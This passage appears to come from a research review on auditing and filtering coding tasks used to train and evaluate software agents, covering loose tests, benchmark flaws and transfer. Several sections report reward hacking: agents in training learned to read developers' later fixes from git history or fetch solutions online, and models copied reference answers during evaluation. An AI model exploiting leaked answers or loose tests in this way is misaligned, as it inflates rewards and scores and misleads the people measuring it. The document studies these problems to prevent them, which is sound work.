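An agent based on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model then examined each remaining task, with access to the reference patch, the tests and a shell. It checked, in a fixed order, whether the reference patch fixes the issue, whether the tests check the behavior requested in the issue, and whether the issue describes the behavior the tests require.

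To answer the second question, the agent wrote its own patches and scored them with the program that supplies the training reward. Some patches, written from the issue alone, were plausible but wrong. If one of these passed, the tests were too loose. Others solved the issue differently from the reference patch, and if one of these failed, the tests were too restrictive.

| Result | Tasks | Share |
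|---|---|---|
| Rejected: tests too loose | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Rejected: tests too restrictive | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Rejected: tests check something else | 885 | 5.0% |
| Rejected: reference patch doesn't fully fix the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| Other problems | 56 | 0.3% |
| Kept with the issue unchanged | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Kept with a rewritten issue | 1,233 | 6.9% |

Only 7,500 of the 17,861 tasks were kept. In an extreme case of loose tests, a user of the image library Pillow reported that inverting a black-and-white image raises an error. The hidden test calls the function without checking the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged earns full reward. At the other extreme, some tests are too strict. An issue for Microsoft's Azure Linux agent reports that the help text omits an option, but a patch that adds the option to the printed text fails because the test requires the function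 to return the text instead of printing it.

Every verdict on the tests is based on a patch that the agent ran, so its opinions matter less than they might. But the agent still decides which patches are wrong, and Liu and colleagues relied on its account of these trials without an independent rerun. The 30.0% is a share of tasks, so it doesn't measure how often an agent in training would write such a patch.

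To test the effect on training, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 7,500 curated tasks and a second copy on 7,500 others drawn from the same three collections in the same proportions. The model trained on curated tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five comparison points. However, the audit had rejected almost all the tasks in the second set. In an uncurated collection, 42% of the tasks would have been sound, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit of filtering.

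A less controlled comparison shows a smaller benefit. The team's best model trained on curated tasks reached 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.0% for an earlier model trained on unmodified R2E-Gym tasks. Both models scored 38.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and the earlier model scored slightly higher on a revised version of that benchmark (60.5% to 59.7%). The training settings also differed, so these results don't refute the case for curation, but they are a reason not to expect too much from it.

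*The Verification Horizon*, a report by Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), also supports filtering, using a different model and task collection. An agent explores each task's container and judges whether the description is clear and whether the tests match it. The second judgement was harder. Given examples and the reference patch, the agent scored 81 on it and 91 on clarity, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. Poor tasks were again far more common among those never solved. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The report shows these results only as training curves and doesn't give the variation between repeated runs, so it is further evidence that filtering helps, but not of how much.

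### Whether stronger tests help

Liu and colleagues tried to make the 5,351 tasks with loose tests usable by strengthening the tests. An agent added or tightened assertions, each of which had to follow from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. The new tests also had to pass the standard check. One task, for example, involved running commands on documentation files. A patch that recognised only the extensions `.md` and `.rst` had passed the original tests, even though users can configure others. One of the new tests tries a custom extension.

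This worked for 4,909 tasks, of which 4,889 went into a paired experiment. Two copies of the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks, one with the original tests and one with the strengthened tests. The model trained with the strengthened tests reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified at step 200, while the model trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% through step 350.

Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit. For their fourth training set, they turned scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 audited tasks. Held-out scores changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, well within the variation between runs. The training reward on those 143 tasks fell by about 13 points, but the reward for patches from the earlier runs fell by about as much when they were rescored with the new tests. So the model had hardly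 adapted to the new tests, and the lower reward mostly reflected stricter scoring.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 9 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Tasks with strengthened tests | 143 of 512 | Nearly all of 4,889 |
| Errors that the new tests target | Damage to existing behaviour | Partial fixes and shortcuts |
| Patches that the new tests must accept | The reference and all other passing patches not judged wrong | The reference |
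| Runs per training set | Three | One |
| Steps compared | 80 | Up to 350 |
| Effect | None detectable | At least 3.6 points |

These findings are compatible. Zhang and colleagues' new tests covered 28% of their tasks and caught a quarter of the wrong patches that passed in training. If strengthening the tests for every task adds 3.6 points, strengthening them for 28% of tasks might add about one. Three runs were too few to detect a gain that small, because scores on SWE-bench Pro varied by several points between runs with the same training set. Liu and colleagues also chose only tasks whose tests they knew to be loose, where stronger tests can help most.

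The paper's result needs to be replicated, because a single run per set can't separate the effect of the tests from luck, although the 3.6-point gain is larger than the roughly two points the paper treats as normal variation. The automatic check would also accept a new test that rejects every correct fix except the reference patch. If many of the new tests have this flaw, the gain came despite it.

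Both experiments use the benchmarks' own tests to compute held-out scores, so an agent that learned to write complete fixes instead of half-finished ones might show little or no improvement.

An experiment on short programs avoids part of this problem by scoring with stricter tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 exercises from MBPP and registered the main hypotheses in advance. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was rewarded using the original tests, about three per exercise, and another using roughly a hundred automatically generated replacements per exercise. After 400 steps, with five runs each, the copy trained with more tests scored only 0.20 points higher on unseen exercises. The upper bound of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75 points, half the margin the plan had set as negligible.

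The small difference is surprising because the looser tests rewarded many programs with real bugs. A review of all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger set of tests would have rejected found that 47.57% were wrong (interval 36.4% to 60.5%). But the rate of such programs didn't rise during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. The model apparently kept making its old mistakes rather than learning to look for gaps in the tests.

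The result may not carry over to repository tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model writing single functions has little chance to find a shortcut, and 400 steps may be too few for a rare one to spread. The review also suggests that the larger set of tests rejected some correct programs, which could have cancelled part of its advantage. However, sampling 16 programs per exercise before training and counting those that passed only the original tests predicted well where false rewards would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80, and this finding should be useful more widely.

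Some false rewards become more common during training. Many containers include the project's later history, where the agent can find the developers' fix. In a run where Liu and colleagues had not removed this history, the share of attempts using commands that reached past the starting commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Using these commands added 0.30 to the average reward. The final patch may be correct, so even better tests would not catch the problem.

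Even after the Qwen team removed later commits, some attempts still retrieved a ready-made solution, for example from the internet. These attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. With the team's quality filter and a monitor that checks how the agent reached its patch, the share of tasks resolved using retrieved solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench, while the share resolved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. *The Verification Horizon* argues from such cases that no fixed reward stays reliable as agents improve. If so, a task admitted today would need another audit when a stronger model trains on it.

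### When to reject, repair or strengthen

The evidence supports different remedies for different faults:

| Fault | Remedy | Example in the `parse_size` task |
|---|---|---|
| The reference patch doesn't solve the problem | Reject the task | The developer's fix leaves `'1.5 MB'` failing |
| The tests require public behaviour that the description omits | Add the requirement to the description | State the message "unknown unit 'XB'" |
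| The tests require a particular implementation | Reject the task | A test calls a private helper function |
| The tests accept a wrong patch | Strengthen the tests | Add a test for `'1.5 GB'` |

The `parse_size` task needs both a repair and a stronger test. The repair is to add the error message to the description, which gives an agent that would have written patch C the information it needs to pass. The stronger test checks `'1.5 GB'`, which patch B fails.

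Liu and colleagues check the reference patch first, then whether the tests are fair, and then whether the issue description is complete. The patch comes first because, if it is wrong, there is nothing reliable to check new tests against. The tests come before the description because an auditor who starts by adding every missing requirement to the description will also add requirements that no user would have, such as the name of a private function. The task would then train the agent to reproduce the developer's implementation.

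Rejecting tasks has the best support, since it accounts for most of the difference in Zhang and colleagues' three-run comparison. Repair does make tasks solvable. On 154 repaired tasks, the model passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight, while its results on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same. It is still unknown whether repaired tasks produce a better agent than replacement tasks. Only 184 of 588 repair attempts passed all the checks, and repair can also reveal too much of the solution. In a task from the data tool DVC, the added requirement had to name the function that the hidden test calls, which also told the agent where to make the change.

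Strengthening a task's tests is worth trying when someone has found a wrong patch that passes them. A new test should accept several correct patches written independently, not just the reference patch, and some tasks can't meet this requirement. Zhang and colleagues could not strengthen 81 tasks with known false acceptances, most often because the reference was the only passing patch that was correct.

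If money is short, auditors should start with the tasks that the model sometimes solves. In the original training set, these tasks produced 461 of the 482 mixed groups from flawed tasks. Auditors can leave the never-solved tasks out of the training set for now, but deleting them permanently would also discard the sound ones, which become useful for training once the model improves.

The audit of SWE-Gym cost at least $1.30 per task in model fees, or about $3,000 in total, not counting some of the agents' work. Reading the tests without running anything would cost less. The two models' initial ratings matched the final verdicts on 91% and 95% of tasks, but those ratings also helped determine the verdicts, so an independent check might show lower agreement.

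Some tasks will remain in dispute. An issue from the medical-imaging library MONAI reports a fault with arrays that have no dimensions, and the hidden test also checks a plain integer. Models from one family rated this unfair because the issue reports the fault only for arrays. Models from the other family noted that the issue traces the fault to a function and demonstrates it with an integer. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the task and then removed it. Removing disputed tasks is a sensible default for a training set, because collections now contain hundreds of thousands of tasks and a replacement is easy to find.

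## Which tasks to admit to a transfer evaluation

A transfer evaluation measures whether training helps an agent on repositories, languages or kinds of task that it never trained on. A task that is good enough to train on may not be good enough to measure transfer, or vice versa, even though both uses need the same kind of environment. Developers who build a transfer evaluation by setting aside part of a good training collection may therefore include unsuitable tasks.

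A training task only has to give a useful signal to one model at one stage of its training. If its tests are wrong, thousands of other tasks dilute the error, and a later evaluation can show whether the training still worked. But no later step corrects errors in the evaluation. If the evaluation's tests reject good patches or its answers have leaked, the conclusion about the model will be wrong.

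Tasks that are useless for training can still be valuable for evaluation. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, tested a model that solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line jobs. The model would have learned nothing from those tasks under group-relative training with a pass-or-fail reward, so a developer could reasonably have left them out of a training set. They were still informative as an evaluation, because the model solved five of them after training on other tasks.

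Tasks that a model has mastered are another example. Liu and colleagues stop training on a task once the model solves it in all eight attempts of a group, which saves computing time. By step 350, they had retired 44% of the training set of their 4-billion-parameter model. When they retested a sample of the retired tasks, the model passed about 95% of attempts at step 350 but only about 85% at step 500. The training reward hardly registered this forgetting because it counted every retired task as solved. An evaluation that dropped mastered tasks would have missed it as well. (A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks forgot almost nothing.)

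The two decisions therefore need different criteria:

| Admit to a training set if | Admit to a transfer evaluation if |
|---|---|
| This model passes some attempts and fails others, or earns useful partial credit | The task represents work worth measuring, whatever the pass rate of the model under test |
| The tests are usually right about the patches this model writes | The tests accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one, whoever wrote it |
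| The task teaches something, even if its repository is familiar | The repository, language or kind of task is absent from training, and the model hasn't seen the solution |
| The agent can't earn reward by fetching a leaked answer | The agent can't reach a leaked answer or influence its own grading |
| It still has something to teach; developers may drop it once the model masters it | It can stay in a fixed version of the benchmark that every model faces |

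### How selection by pass rate inflates a score

Suppose a team has 100 candidate tasks for an evaluation. Training has changed which tasks its model is good at, but the starting model and the trained model both succeed in 50% of attempts. To make sure the tasks are solvable, the team runs the trained model once on each task and admits only the tasks it solves. Both models then make a fresh attempt at each admitted task.

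| Candidates | Trained model's chance | Starting model's chance | Admitted | Trained model solves | Starting model solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 80% | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| 25 | 80% | 20% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 25 | 20% | 80% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 25 | 20% | 20% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 50% on average | 50% on average | 50 | 34 (68%) | 25 (50%) |

The evaluation shows an 18-point gain from training that achieved nothing overall. In general, if a model's chance of success has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across tasks, its expected score on tasks admitted after one success is

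$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

which here is 0.5 + 0.09/0.5 = 0.68. If the team reused the first attempts instead of running new ones, the trained model would score 100%.

Admitting only tasks that the starting model failed would also create a false gain of 18 points, since the starting model would score 32% and the trained model 50%. A team that needs proof that a task is solvable can use the reference patch or have an engineer solve the task independently.

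Selecting tasks by pass rate is fine for studying training. Liu and colleagues picked 160 tasks that their model had solved at least once in four attempts, then checked whether their training method could master all of them. A method that can't master them has a fault, but success on those tasks doesn't measure transfer.

Choosing a model by its score on the evaluation tasks causes a similar bias. Training produces many saved versions of a model, and the one that scores highest on a benchmark does so partly by luck. Zhang and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing a version by its score on 100 separate tasks, and Mehta and colleagues avoided it by deciding in advance to use the final version.

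### Repositories and solutions the model has seen

Jain and colleagues left out the repositories that R2E-Gym shares with SWE-bench, which shrank the collection by 44%, from 8,135 tasks to 4,578. Most of the removed tasks were presumably as good for training as the rest.

An agent that has practised on a project knows where its code is, how its developers name things and how they word error messages. It would do better on new issues from the same project, and might even pass unfair tests by guessing the expected wording. Removing only the tasks that appear in both collections would have been less work, but it would have left this advantage in place. A company that wants an agent for its own code would welcome the advantage, but it doesn't show transfer to new repositories.

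A transfer evaluation should test other programming languages separately. Liu and colleagues trained only on Python tasks, and their 4-billion-parameter model improved by 21.8 points on a benchmark that also includes Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. It improved by 21.5 points on the Python part alone, so it must also have improved on the other languages taken together.

Removing repositories from the training tasks doesn't remove them from the base model's pretraining data. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 tested three models from different companies for signs of such exposure. It prompted them about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details. Each model could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one Django task, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter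 that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later Django release.

Memory helps most on unfair tasks, which a capable model would fail if it had not seen them before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On such tasks, a model can score higher because it remembers more, even if it is no better at programming.

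### Tests that are fair to every valid solution

The same February 2026 post reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, a hidden test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names.

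The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. Those flawed tasks number 82, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may contain more. The audit shows why a benchmark's builders shouldn't treat failure as proof of difficulty. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay drawing on the experience of Terminal-Bench contributors, describes task writers who start with a solvable task and delete words from the instructions until the models fail. One useful check Bercovich suggests is to temporarily tell an agent which method to use. If the agent still fails, the verifier may be at fault.

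OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). A contributor to the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audited the full set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

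Models can still pass some of the tasks that OpenAI labeled "broken" in its audit. The best models were passing 80.3% of all tasks, so if 30% are broken, they were passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have loose tests. The engineers named loose tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, discarded 89 and left 251 unchanged apart from improvements to the shared grading program, so 642 tasks remain. The most common repair was to the grading files and environments (228 tasks), followed by adding a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions omitted (119 tasks).

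One task involves listing the applications on a Mac. Agents reported `Sample.app`, as the instructions implied, but the test expected `Sample`, and no model solved the task. After the instructions were changed to require removing the extension, all five systems tested on it succeeded.

The team never changed a test to match the instructions, and discarded a task if the only way to fix it was to reveal incidental details of the reference patch. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then had to solve each repaired task from the new instructions. This is a much better check than running the reference patch again, although one engineer's success doesn't show that every valid solution passes.

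Such care takes too long for most training sets. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that the final audits flagged, or about two hours per task. If the same share of SWE-Universe's 807,693 tasks were flagged, the work would take over 400,000 hours.

The repair did less to address wrong patches that pass the tests. Neither of the two final audits examined agents' passing patches. One compared instructions, tests and reference patches without running anything, and the other looked for unfair failures in agents' attempts. The team discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests and strengthened the tests of one other. OpenAI's engineers had named loose tests as the main problem in about twice as many tasks. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in its developer's own agent software, resolves 99.4% of the repaired tasks, but some of its passing patches may still be wrong.

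Repairing a flawed benchmark can reveal differences that its flaws hid. After training, Liu and colleagues' models with 4 and 9 billion parameters scored 38.3% and 39.6% on the original SWE-bench Pro, but 59.7% and 70.2% on the repaired version. Training had raised the larger model's score by 7.7 points on the original and 21.4 points on the repaired version. Impossible tasks alone can't explain this gap, since even if 30% of the tasks were impossible, a 21.4-point gain would shrink only to about 15 points. Clearer instructions and better grading on other tasks probably account for some of the rest.

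Dan and colleagues also offer a harder set of 51 tasks, chosen mainly because at least two of five model families had failed them. Scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, which helps separate the systems. But the set is biased against any model whose failures helped select the tasks, so it is better suited to comparing newer models. The team edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks after selecting them, so some of the original failures may have been due to flaws in the tasks.

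An evaluation task can also break after it is admitted. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found 28 tasks in need of repair, about a third of the benchmark. The instructions didn't match the verifier in 57% of these, and in 43% something outside the task, such as a software package or web page, had changed since its release. Because repairs change scores, *TestJack* (2026), another audit of coding benchmarks, pins each benchmark to an exact version. A comparison of a model before and after training should also use one exact version of the benchmark.

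### Answers that leak during the test

Agents can sometimes find a published solution during an evaluation. Liu and colleagues measured how this affects scores with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which made 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks in the usual setup and 60 in a sealed one. In the usual setup, it used leaked answers in 19 attempts and resolved 65.0%. In the sealed setup, it used none and resolved 50.0%. The 15-point difference amounts to nine attempts and has a standard error of about nine points, so it is uncertain how much the leaked answers inflate the score.

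A larger check supports this. While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the source, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions.

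Comparing two models doesn't cancel out this error. Training can make an agent better at searching, and therefore at finding leaked answers, which would raise its score even if its programming hadn't improved.

Dan and colleagues therefore let the agent contact only the service that runs the model, and they grade its patch in a fresh copy of the environment. The fresh copy also prevents an agent from passing because of changes it made outside the patch. Some tasks need outside resources, however, and Liu and colleagues had to exclude a few SWE-bench Verified tasks that they couldn't grade in isolation. Isolation also can't stop a model from using a solution it memorised before the test. Evaluators need new tasks to prevent that, preferably private ones, though other researchers can't easily check whether private tasks are fair.

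### What transferred from 1,700 expert-built tasks

Mehta and colleagues tested transfer more broadly than the other training studies did. They work at Surge AI, the data company that built the training tasks, so they have an interest in a good result. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters (32 billion active at a time), using only reinforcement learning.

The training set had 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. In the repository tasks, the agent changed an existing project, and hidden tests checked that the new behaviour was correct and that existing behaviour still worked. Experts wrote these repository tasks from scratch, with specifications that list each requirement. In the command-line tasks, the agent worked in a command-line environment to produce a specified result, which an expert-written verifier inspected.

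The reward gives partial credit:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all pass-to-pass tests pass}] \times \frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{j=1}^{N_F} F_j$$

where $F_j$ is the result of one of the $N_F$ checks on the requested behaviour. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks a single pass-to-pass test earns nothing. (The command-line tasks have no pass-to-pass tests.) This lets the model learn from hard tasks. With a pass-or-fail reward and a 5% chance of success, 66% of groups of eight would have equal rewards and teach nothing.

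After about one pass through the tasks, the model improved on all six benchmarks that the researchers tried:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Difference from training | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, original version | 731 | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
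| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Same format, different agent software | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Whole systems that take hours to build, different agent software | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

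The individual gains are uncertain because each comes from a single run, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon amounts to only four tasks. Together, the gains are good evidence of some transfer. The combined gain is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, when Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 are counted once. The researchers collected their training tasks before DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, and SWE-Marathon came out, so they can't have used those benchmarks to choose the tasks.

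The evidence for transfer to different agent software is weaker. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the "before" score comes from an outside organisation's runs, so other differences in setup may have contributed to the gain. The only other evidence is the four extra tasks on SWE-Marathon. The "before" score for DeepSWE is also an outside one, but the researchers' own run of the starting model gave only 26.5%, so the table may understate the gain.

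It is also unclear how new the repositories were. The researchers checked that no training task overlaps with a benchmark task or derives from one. Jain and colleagues also removed shared repositories, but this study doesn't report doing so. It is therefore stronger evidence of transfer to new tasks than to new repositories.

The experiment doesn't show what produced the gains either. The researchers didn't train on the two kinds of task separately, so the command-line tasks may have helped with repository work or contributed nothing to it. They also didn't train a comparison model on the same number of ordinary GitHub tasks, so the benefit of expert-built tasks remains untested.

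Their explanation is that the model learned to finish its work. The starting model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the starting model wrote two functions in the wrong place and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the specified place and passed all 137. The median DeepSWE attempt also fell from 150 steps to 98.

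This explanation is plausible, but the researchers mostly read pairs of attempts where the starting model failed and the trained model passed. Such pairs will make the trained model look more careful, whatever training did overall. A random sample of pairs would also include tasks that only the starting model solved and show how often the trained model still makes the same mistakes.

### Why a held-out score can't show fewer wrong patches

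Some wrong patches pass the hidden tests of a held-out benchmark, so a model can stop writing such patches without its score changing. If a model wrote patch B for the `parse_size` task before training and patch A afterwards, it would pass both times. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their experiment with strengthened tests.

The score can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose that a model attempts 100 held-out tasks, and compare three possible results of training:

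| | Correct, passes | Wrong, passes | Fails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60% |
| Result 1 | 58 | 2 | 40 | 60% |
| Result 2 | 52 | 2 | 46 | 54% |
| Result 3 | 50 | 16 | 34 | 66% |

Results 1 and 2 are both improvements, with more correct patches and fewer wrong ones that pass, but the score stays the same in one and falls in the other. Result 3 has the highest score but no more correct patches than before. The gain that Liu and colleagues found after strengthening their training tests is encouraging, but it therefore can't show that their model wrote fewer wrong patches that pass.

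To measure this, evaluators would have to check both models' passing patches with something stricter than the benchmark's tests, such as each project's full test suite plus new tests based on the issue. They should write the new tests before seeing either model's patches, because tests built from the starting model's known mistakes would reject more of that model's patches and exaggerate the improvement.

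The evaluation should report the number of wrong passing patches per attempt, because the share of passing patches that are wrong also falls when a model solves more tasks. Evaluators would need about 430 tasks, with one attempt per model on each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10 to 5 wrong passing patches per 100 attempts. A benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified would be large enough, provided its task descriptions are clear enough for reviewers to agree on which patches are correct.
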